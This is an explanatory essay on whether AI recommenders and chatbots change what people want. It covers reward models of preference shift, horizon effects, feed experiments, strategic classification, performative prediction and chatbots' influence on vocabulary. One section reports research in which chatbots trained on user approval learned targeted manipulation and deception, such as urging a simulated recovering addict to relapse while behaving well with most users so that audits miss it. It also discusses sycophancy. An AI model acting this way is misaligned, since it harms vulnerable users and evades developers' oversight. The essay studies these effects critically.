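Russell makes three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The first is that an influence incentive exists, meaning that the policy that scores best under the system's objective is one that changes the user's preferences. The second is that real systems find and follow such policies, and the third is that users have changed as a result. Mathematics can establish the incentive, and experiments on trained systems can show whether they find such policies, but only studies of people can show that users have changed.

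### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, so it cannot represent a person whose judgements change. Carroll and colleagues therefore proposed the dynamic-reward Markov decision process in 2024. It has a whole family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's cognitive state: their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge what happens. The transition rule gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the person,

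T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

so an action a_t can change either or both.

This leaves open whose judgement counts when a person changes half-way through. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning settles the matter without anybody having decided it. It receives a click, or no click, from the user as he is at that moment, so it maximises

R_{θ_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{θ_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_{θ_{H−1}}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

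Each step is scored by a possibly different version of the user. Carroll and colleagues call this total the real-time reward.

Bob's case shows what can go wrong. He would want conspiracy theories only if a system had already made him a believer. At each step, the system can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his old self. His scores are the same as Diana's. The old Bob gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to seeing conspiracy theories, while the believer gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing them.

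If the system shows them from the start, Bob still has his original views at the first step and rates it −100. By the second step he is a believer and rates it 100, so the total after two steps is zero. If the system leaves him alone, he rates every step 10.

| Steps the system counts (H) | Total if it leaves Bob alone | Total if it shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
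| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Over H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H, and influencing him earns −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. The second total is larger once H exceeds about 2.2, so influencing him earns more over three or more steps. The system also has no reason to delay. With three steps left, influencing him immediately earns 100, while waiting one step first earns 10 − 100 + 100 = 10.

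If Bob objected more strongly, that would only delay the result. If he scored his first conspiracy video at −1,000, influencing him would benefit the system from the thirteenth step instead of the third.

By Bob's original standards, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −300, so the old Bob would disagree that the system is doing its job just because he ends up with what he wants. The total of 100 comes from adding the old Bob's score for the first step to the believer's scores for the other two. This assumes that a point is worth the same for both, and that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

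Another objection is that if Bob would hate to become a believer, perhaps he should score the first step low enough to outweigh everything the believer would later enjoy. But the believer could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues discuss this objection and compare it to strategic voting.

Bob's scores are also invented numbers that he might plausibly give if asked. The example proves that maximising real-time reward can favour an influence that the person objects to in advance, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

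Chatbot ratings can create a stronger incentive to influence people, because people usually give them after reading the answer. If the believer judged the whole episode afterwards, he would score even the first conspiracy video at 100, whereas Bob would score being left alone at 10. A system that planned only one step ahead would then gain by influencing him, because nobody would be left to object. Carroll and colleagues think that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this arrangement, and that it may reward a model for winning raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The resemblance is loose, however, because one answer seldom changes what a rater wants, and the rater is usually not the person the chatbot will later serve.

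### Longer horizons

The structure of Bob's case may be common. The system loses some reward once by influencing the person and gains some at every later step, so over a long enough horizon the gains will make up for any fixed loss. Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect for a simplified setting without chance, where the person has only two possible reward functions and starts with the first. One action, in a situation the system can reach, switches the person permanently to the second.

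The theorem compares average rewards per step over an unlimited future. For a policy π that starts in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, the average is

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) × (total real-time reward over h steps).

If some policy earns a higher average reward after the switch than any policy can earn without it, the theorem guarantees that every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. Roughly, if the switch adds g per step and requires giving up C in total, it is worthwhile when the horizon H is greater than C/g. For Bob, g is 90 and C is 200, which gives 2.2 again. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system leaves him alone, but the same calculation applies to him.

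The theorem assumes that a changed user yields more reward in the long run. Whether that is true of actual people on an actual platform is an empirical question, so the theorem does not show that feeds have an incentive to change their users. The horizon that is "long enough" may also be longer than any company uses. But the theorem does undermine the idea that people's dislike of being changed will protect them, because that dislike appears in C, and the extra reward eventually outweighs any finite C.

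### Why short horizons do not remove the problem

An obvious remedy is to make the system optimise over fewer steps. With a horizon of one or two, it would not change the old Bob. It also could not learn influence that takes ten steps to work, because training would never reach the tenth step.

However, a system that counts only the next step can still do harm. If a friend had already converted Bob, the system would compare 100 for another conspiracy video with −100 for leaving him alone, so it would keep him a believer.

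Short horizons can also make influencing users more rewarding, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of clickbait. A user who trusts the feed engages more with a misleading headline than with honest news, but the headline disillusions him and he then engages less. With made-up values, the trusting user's engagement might be 3 for clickbait and 2 for news, and the disillusioned user's only 0.5 for anything.

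| Steps counted | Honest news throughout | Clickbait first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |

A system that counts reward over one step chooses clickbait, while one that counts two or more steps chooses news, because its total includes the later loss from reduced trust. Influence therefore benefits only a short-sighted system in this example. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, successfully according to Carroll and colleagues. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn to make viewing addictive, which takes longer to do and longer to produce a gain.

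Some earlier researchers recommended short horizons and others long ones, and each side was right about some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues also constructed a case in which neither remedy is reliable. Influence gives the system a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step, while doing nothing gives 1 per step. The system gains from influence if it counts between 6 and 15 steps, but not if it counts fewer or more. A company that tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence people at either, and might wrongly conclude that 10 was safe too.

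They expect such cases to be less typical than Bob's, in which influence keeps benefiting the system once it starts to. But to judge the danger from the system's time horizon, a developer also needs to know how the system's actions affect its users.

### Do systems find the incentive?

An incentive affects a system's behaviour only if training finds a policy that exploits it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that training can find such a policy even when developers reward only the next step. They used population-based training, in which several copies of a system learn side by side and the more successful copies periodically replace the others.

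Engineers might run ten copies of a feed for a month, each with its own group of users. Each copy learns only from the next click, so none is trained to plan ahead, but one happens to shift its users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. It has the most clicks at the end of the month, so the engineers duplicate it and discard the rest. The monthly selection therefore favours influence that takes weeks to increase clicks. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game, in which a sacrifice now raises the reward later, and with a simulated recommender. In both, this kind of selection could produce far-sighted behaviour in learners that should have been short-sighted.

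A company that tests rival versions of its feed for several weeks and keeps the most engaging one may be making a similar selection. Carroll and colleagues likewise warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted.

In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues studied preferences directly. At each step, a simulated user chose one item from a list, and the user's tastes then shifted according to a model that economists had proposed. The researchers compared a recommender trained by reinforcement learning with one that considered only the next choice. The baseline recommender picked items at random to approximate having no recommender.

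When users were shown random items, their tastes drifted in one direction but stayed fairly spread out. The recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved their tastes to a single spot on the other side. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Planning ahead therefore increased the shift in this simulation but was not necessary for it.

To measure the shift, the researchers asked how much the items users chose would have appealed to them if their tastes had developed without the recommender. If a clip is worth 0.9 to a viewer now but would otherwise have been worth 0.3, the difference of 0.6 counts against the recommender. On this kind of measure, reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the short-sighted recommender, which did 40% worse than a version with a penalty for shifting preferences. The percentages depend on how the researchers designed the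 simulated users, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gaps.

Carroll and colleagues also used the simulation to test whether a company could foresee such shifts. They trained a model on records of past choices and used it to predict how tastes would change under a recommender that the users had never used. It did almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. However, they had to assume a particular link between what users prefer and what they choose, and nobody could establish that link from the dieter's behaviour. Real records would also have to come from a wide variety of past recommenders, or the predictions might fail for a new one.

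None of this shows that commercial systems behave the same way. The 2022 paper co-written by Russell concedes that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Two years later, Carroll and colleagues still called it an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined the same question for chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to maximise positive feedback from users simulated by another language model. The conversations included therapy, help with bookings, personal advice and political questions. The chatbots learned to manipulate or deceive users where doing so reliably earned approval. One encouraged a simulated user recovering from a drug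 addiction to take the drug again.

Training did not eliminate such advice, even though most people would not reward it. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved acceptably with everybody else, so a developer who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Additional safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

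These experiments are good evidence that training produces manipulative strategies when the feedback rewards them, but weaker evidence for Russell's claim. Some users were susceptible from the start, so the chatbots mostly had to find the people who would approve of bad advice and did not have to make anyone susceptible. The researchers also decided in advance what each simulated user would reward, and real people may react differently.

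OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, later gave some evidence that training on users' ratings can go wrong outside a simulation. Nobody has shown that the updated model singled out susceptible users or changed what they wanted, and flattery can earn an immediate good rating without doing either.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports two experiments in which about 1,600 people in all talked to chatbots about personal conflicts. Those who received sycophantic replies became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A system trained on those ratings would be rewarded for replies that changed people in this way.

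Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, liked a chatbot less when it became more sycophantic, but they were not discussing personal conflicts. So the incentive probably depends on the subject of the conversation. Because the researchers in both studies set the level of sycophancy themselves, neither study shows whether training would have produced the profitable level.

### Have feeds changed people?

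In 2022, Franklin and colleagues considered it evident that AI systems designed with the help of behavioural science change what people do, but "less evident" that they change what people prefer. Researchers have since published several large experiments on feeds, most of which measured political attitudes, such as feelings about the other party or the policies people favour. These attitudes are not quite preferences in the sense used here, but they are closer to preferences than clicks are.

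Two of the largest experiments took place on Meta's platforms around the 2020 US election, and neither found an effect on attitudes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. The users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. But their positions on issues, hostility to the other party and political knowledge did not change significantly.

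In an experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut material from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months. They reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that this had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims.

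The YouTube experiments reported by Liu, Hu and colleagues in 2025 support the same conclusion. Nearly 9,000 people used a video site the researchers built to resemble YouTube, with recommendations that were either balanced or slanted to one side. The slant changed what some people watched but had little detectable effect on their opinions. Each person spent only a short time on the site, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

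The results from X, formerly Twitter, are different. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users in 2023 to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more and moved towards conservative positions. For example, they became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine also shifted. Hostility between parties and people's own party allegiance did not change significantly.

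People who switched the algorithm off did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm had shown more conservative content and less from traditional news media, and users who were new to it began following conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was off, so the activists also appeared in their chronological feeds.

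This asymmetry makes the Meta experiments less reassuring than they seem. Participants had used the ranking algorithm for years before the researchers removed it and measured what changed. If a feed's main effect comes early and then persists, such an experiment will not detect it. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the experiments did not test the usual algorithm.

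*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run without help from a platform. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules either up or down. People who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 0 to 100 scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The change is small, but ten days is a short time, and the extension did not alter whom people followed.

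These experiments make it likely that the order of a feed can change some attitudes slightly, and that the effect varies with the content, the platform and the user's history with it. They do not support the claim that feeds in general have made their users extreme. In the X experiment, people's views on particular questions changed, but their dislike of the other party did not.

### Exposure and optimisation

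Evidence that a feed has changed its users would not confirm Russell's argument that the change happens because it raises the feed's score. Piccardi and colleagues themselves chose which posts to move, so no system gained from the result. In the X experiment, engagement and conservative opinions both rose, but people may have engaged more simply because the posts were more gripping. Twitter's ranking around that time relied on predictions of people's immediate reactions to each tweet. Such a ranking can change people's opinions as a side effect, whether or not the new opinions make them click more.

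Researchers have also formalised this distinction, though not always in the same way. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an influence incentive whenever every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes side effects. In their example, a system whose only goal is to act as randomly as possible has an influence incentive because its random actions happen to change people, even though people's preferences make no difference to its score. Tom Everitt and others use a narrower definition, under which a system has an incentive to control something only if controlling it could change the system's score.

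The broad definition is the useful one for a person whom a feed has changed, because the change is just as real if nobody profited from it. Russell's argument depends on the narrow one. To test his argument, researchers would need to compare feeds that differ only in how far ahead they optimise, and check whether the feed that optimises further ahead moves people more towards tastes that earn it clicks. Researchers made that comparison in the simulations, with invented users. The field experiments compared ranking with no ranking, or one mixture of posts with another, but did not vary how far ahead the feeds optimised.

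## How do people behave when a machine judges them or learns from them?

A feed can change its users without their noticing, but people also change their behaviour for machines on purpose. A job applicant who hears that software will read her application may rewrite it to suit the software. She still wants the same job, so at first only her behaviour has changed. If she keeps writing this way for long enough, she may come to want to write this way, though she started it as a tactic.

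### Playing to a known rule

*Strategic Classification* (2015), by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues, treats this kind of adjustment as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury announces a rule f that accepts or rejects people based on features such as test scores. The Contestant sees the rule and can change his features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), so he picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). The Jury wants its verdicts to match what was true of people before they changed their features, so it looks for the rule that will be right most often once everybody has responded to it.

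Suppose a college wants students whose real score is at least 60. A place is worth 10 to each applicant, and cramming, which teaches them nothing, costs 1 for every point it adds. If the college sets the pass mark at 60, anyone with a real score of 50 or more can get in, by cramming if necessary. If it sets the mark at 70, only those with a real score of at least 60 will find it worthwhile to reach the mark, so the college admits the students it wants. But students with real scores between 60 and 70 now have to cram, although they were already good enough. If cramming costs poorer applicants 2 a point, adding more than five points isn't worthwhile for them, and the college will reject those with real scores between 60 and 65.

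The best rule is easy to find here because the costs are simple. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), a rule that no small change would improve is probably also hard to find. An organisation may therefore have to accept a rule that people can partly game.

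### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Unlike the Contestant, real people often neither know the rule nor calculate their best response, but a model can still change their behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, covers this wider case. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that the framework assumes people's responses vary smoothly with the model, and does not specify what they are trying to achieve.

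If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the data that people produce once the model is in use. Retraining means choosing the next model to fit the data that the last one produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ_t).

A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

A video service might predict how many clips its viewers will watch in an evening and queue that many. Without a queue, they would watch 10 on average, and each queued clip would raise that average by half a clip. They would then watch an average of 10 + θ/2 clips, where θ is the latest prediction.

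| | Prediction | Clips watched | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first model | none | 10 | – |
| First model | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Second model | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Third model | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| After many rounds | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The process settles at 20 because 20 is the only number that equals 10 plus half of itself. In general, if viewing is a + kθ and k is between 0 and 1, the process settles at a/(1 − k). With k at 0.9 it would settle at 100 clips, and with k at 1 or more it would never settle. Perdomo and colleagues likewise proved that retraining converges when changes in the model do not change the data too much.

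Individual viewers still vary around the average, but the systematic error has vanished and viewing has doubled. From the falling error, an engineer could conclude only that people watch 20 clips when the service queues 20, not that the service has worked out what they like. The last model's accuracy is no evidence that the service understood what anybody wanted before it started, or that viewers have since come to want 20 clips. They may just be too tired to stop the queue.

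Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest error once its own influence on people is counted. In the example, both models predict 20. But suppose long queues also make people's viewing more erratic. Retraining still ends at 20, but a somewhat lower prediction would give a smaller total error because it would keep viewing more regular. A system that searched for this optimum would choose its prediction partly for its effect on people, much as Russell feared.

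Retraining can preserve some information about what people were like beforehand. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the model cannot influence at least a small component of what it predicts, such as an item's real quality. He proves that retraining then converges to the direction of this component, as long as the engineers use a suitable form of regularisation, a technique that usually keeps a model's parameters small. The direction can be preserved even if the size changes. For example, if viewers would watch 10 cooking clips and 5 football clips on their own, and each queued clip adds half a clip of its kind, retraining settles at 20 and 10, which is still two to one. However, plain retraining can even change which kind is watched more. If each queued football clip adds 0.8 of a clip instead, football settles at 25 and overtakes cooking, which stays at 20.

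### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) found a similar rise in accuracy with an AI that made no real predictions. They adapted Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that Box B held the $3 only if an AI had predicted they would leave Box A, and that nothing they did now could change what was in the box.

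In one of the four studies, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. The AI "predicted" that some of them would take both boxes and that the others would take only Box B. It kept the same prediction for each person in every round, yet overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Most of the rise has a simpler explanation. It came from people whose AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had an obvious reason to take both next time, even without any faith in the AI. But an observer who saw only the accuracy figures might have thought the AI was learning about the participants.

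The evidence that people defer to a predictor comes from the single-round studies. In the larger one, with 601 people, 45% gave up the guaranteed dollar after reading that an AI had predicted their choice, and 42% did so after also chatting with an AI. Only 15% did so when a random device had filled the box. Participants rarely cited a preference for one option, so the prediction seems to have changed how they reasoned about the boxes more than what they wanted. In hypothetical scenarios about job interviews, phone coupons and freelance work, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by an AI.

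### Job applicants and the machine they imagine

Applicants rarely know how an employer's software scores them, so they have to guess. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants in total. People who thought an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

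In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how they would approach a task, on scales from 1 to 7. With an AI assessor, the average rating for analytical thinking was 6.00, compared with 5.59 with a human assessor, and the average for intuition was 4.20, compared with 4.82. Participants also believed the AI would put much more weight on analytical qualities.

This belief seems to drive the effect. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to think of reasons their expectations about the algorithm could be wrong, people described themselves much as they would to a human. When the researchers suggested that an algorithm might also judge emotion and intuition, people presented themselves as slightly more intuitive than they did to a human. Unlike the Contestant in Hardt's model, they were adapting to their beliefs about the machine, which may have little to do with how it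 actually works.

Most of the participants were online volunteers without a job at stake, but some of the evidence comes closer to real hiring:

- Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based assessment. The more strongly applicants suspected that an algorithm had assessed them, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12.
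- The researchers also advertised the same event-planning job twice on the freelancing site Upwork. The 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor and 4.02 when it mentioned a human. The site did not allow properly random assignment, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.
- In a third study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own attributes, four of them analytical, to qualify for a pool of paid research participants. The ranks of the analytical attributes can add up to anything from 10, the most analytical, to 26. The median was 16 for an algorithm and 18, exactly neutral, for a person.

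These effects are mostly small, but they can matter near a cut-off. In a study of 1,138 people who described themselves twice, Goergen and colleagues calculated that an employer who required a score above 6 would accept 27% of participants under AI assessment but not under human assessment. That figure probably overstates the effect of the assessor, because people's answers vary from one session to the next, as the kidney study showed, and some would cross the cut-off by chance.

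The same study gives the best evidence on whether the change lasts. People's average score for analytical thinking was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. The researchers invited them back at least four days later and assigned many of them to a different assessor. Those who moved from a human to an AI scored higher than before, and those who moved from an AI to a human scored lower. People presented themselves as more analytical to an AI and stopped when the assessor changed, as they would if they were fitting their answers to an audience. Emanuel de Bellis, one of the researchers, goes further than these data when he says in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* that "We become what we believe AI wants to see". Repeated assessment over a career might have a deeper effect, but the studies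 did not follow anybody for that long.

The finding has held up in the team's own replications, four of which varied the setting, wording and measure. Independent replications with real applicants would be more convincing, particularly now that applicants have more experience of chatbots that discuss feelings. The effect was clearer in participants under 62 than in older ones. Employers could reduce it by having a human make the final decision. When participants heard that an AI would screen them but a human would decide, their answers fell between those for an AI alone and those for a human alone.

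### People who know they are training a machine

People whose choices train a machine have a different reason to change them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A person who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject very low ones.

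In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. About half of them knew that their answers would train an AI that they would play against in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less. The published statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 339 people, added a group whose AI would play only against others. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who would face the AI themselves, and the difference from participants who were not training an AI was larger than in the first experiment, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Participants had little money at stake, however. They received only 5% of the money from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

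Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same pattern in five experiments, which had roughly 200 to 300 participants each according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When people who had trained the AI played again, they kept rejecting more unfair offers, even though the researchers had told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit, unlike the self-presentation of the job applicants, who changed back when their assessor changed.

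It is less clear whether participants were trying to teach the AI anything. TRIADS, the university institute that helped fund the research, reports that people rejected unfair offers about as often when nobody in the study would ever meet the AI they had trained, which left them little reason to give up money to teach it. The training groups in the 2023 experiments also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that an AI was learning from them, and they may have behaved more fairly because they felt watched. Wouter Kool himself suggested that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

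Later experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) support that suggestion. An AI learned from participants' responses to offers how to respond to the offers participants would make in a later session. A calculating participant would therefore accept unfair offers, both to collect the money now and to teach the AI to accept stingy offers later. But people rejected unfair offers. They seem to have followed a sense of fairness without working out what the AI would learn.

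Whatever the motive, a developer who treats these answers as ordinary choices will misread them. A participant who rejects $3 does so because she wants people, or machines, to make fair offers, not because she values $3 at less than nothing. A system that interpreted her refusal as a wish for fair offers would have learned something true about her. This is the dieter's problem again, except that here recording the behaviour has changed it. Raters who compare answers for a chatbot developer also know that they are training a model. Their choices may reflect how they would like to appear, or how they think a chatbot ought to behave, which the developer might well prefer to know.

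People can also have much worse aims than fairness. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### When a measure becomes a goal

The ultimatum game suggests that a way of behaving can outlast the reason for it, but it does not show that people's wants have changed. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how they might. He tells of John and Shelley, who went on a long holiday in Europe with one of his relatives. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed that they had not reached the day's step target. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always in view,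 and their Fitbits had no similar measure for art or friendship.

He calls this value capture. A person has values that are rich and subtle, or still forming. Their surroundings then present a simplified version, often a number. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says "the simplified version takes over", meaning that it comes to dominate the person's reasoning though they haven't adapted it to their own circumstances.

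His best-documented example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News & World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, some schools specialised in academic research and others in corporate law or in serving poor communities, and choosing between them made students think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. The ranking formula did not measure many of these aims. A school that kept to its mission fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, so most schools changed their priorities.

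The administrators may have valued their old missions as much as ever and still felt forced to chase the ranking, like the Contestant, who changes his features but keeps his aims. Nguyen thinks the students' aims changed. According to Espeland and Sauder, most of them came to care about the rankings directly and assumed the point was to get into the "best" school on the list.

People who make videos or posts for a ranked feed have the administrators' reason to chase clicks, because a low-ranked post reaches hardly anyone. They may also come to care about the numbers for their own sake, like the students. Nguyen gives the familiar example of people who join Twitter to have fun and connect with others, and end up caring more about likes and followers. He does not measure how many people this happens to, so his example is weaker evidence than the experiments on applicants.

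The evidence about the students also has another possible explanation. Employers care about rankings too, so a student who talks about nothing else may be sensibly considering her career. Espeland and Sauder drew on online discussions, which cannot easily show which students would still want the top-ranked school if employers ignored the rankings. The Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, partly avoids this difficulty. Governments became very keen to move up it even though no concrete reward depended on their position and its creators had warned that it was a gross simplification. But governments like prestige, which can explain their interest without any change in what they value.

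### Simple measures as tools

People buy step counters because they want to walk more and know they won't manage it without help. At the end of a working day, a target of 8,000 steps is easier to act on than a vague wish to be healthy. On this view, a simple measure helps people do what they already wanted to do, and John and Shelley are a rare exception.

Nguyen accepts most of this. He agrees that step counters seem to work, and he does not count every use of a metric as capture. He imagines using a step counter himself to get rid of the stiffness and clumsiness that come from too much time at a laptop. He would follow the number from day to day, but after a few months he would ask whether he felt better and use his fuller idea of health to decide whether to keep, change or drop the target.

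The two cases differ when the number conflicts with what the person values. An hour of canoeing, for example, adds almost nothing to a step count. Someone who uses the count as a tool goes canoeing anyway, while someone captured by it goes for a walk instead. Most people probably do some of each, and the reply is right about them as long as they sometimes check whether the target still suits them.

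It is less successful against a subtler case that Nguyen calls application capture. A scholar may say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, and mean it. But she gradually comes to judge her papers by how often other people cite them, and then writes more like the ones that did well. She would say that citations are only a tool, but if she never checks them against anything else, she ends up choosing her work by citations, even though a survey of her values would show no change.

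## What do people take over from the outputs of machines?

People also pick things up from machines when they have no visible score to raise, unlike a scholar who writes for citations. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may unknowingly start using words that it uses often. Borrowed words hardly matter, but people may pick up ideas, opinions and judgements in the same way, and these are more closely tied to what they want.

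### Words

Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" very often. After OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, the word became much more common in scientific abstracts. But abstracts are poor evidence about scientists' own vocabulary, because ChatGPT may have written or edited them. Unscripted speech is better evidence, since speakers have to choose their own words.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. They have since extended the study to April 2026. They used software to remove episodes that sounded scripted, leaving 824,634. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the usage of other words that had risen and fallen with "delve" before ChatGPT's release. The table shows how far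 the actual use of "delve" was above or below this estimate.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

Only the early rises in science and technology and in business were statistically significant. The decline began around mid-2024, when OpenAI was replacing the model behind its free service and people were learning to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues suspect that speakers then began to avoid it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which are less notorious, remained more common than expected. Twenty-eight of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT became more common after its release, 13 of them clearly so.

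In a smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared about 11 million words of science and technology podcasts from before 2022 with 11 million from after it. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while 87 of their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or one extra use in every 730,000 words, though this increase was too small to rule out chance. The comparison also cannot separate ChatGPT's influence from a change of subject. For example, "align" was one of the five words that rose significantly, but guests on technology podcasts had more reason to discuss AI alignment after 2022.

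Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause. They had 496 people play 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, without the chatbot. In these descriptions, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

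People pick up words from each other to a similar extent, so a chatbot may not be unusually influential in a single conversation. But hundreds of millions of people talk to the same few models. The experiment followed its participants for only a few minutes after the game, so it doesn't show whether they were still saying "mug" the next day.

### Style

Writing assistants can influence people more directly, by suggesting the next few words as they type. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email their boss asking for leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o. The first food it suggested to the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

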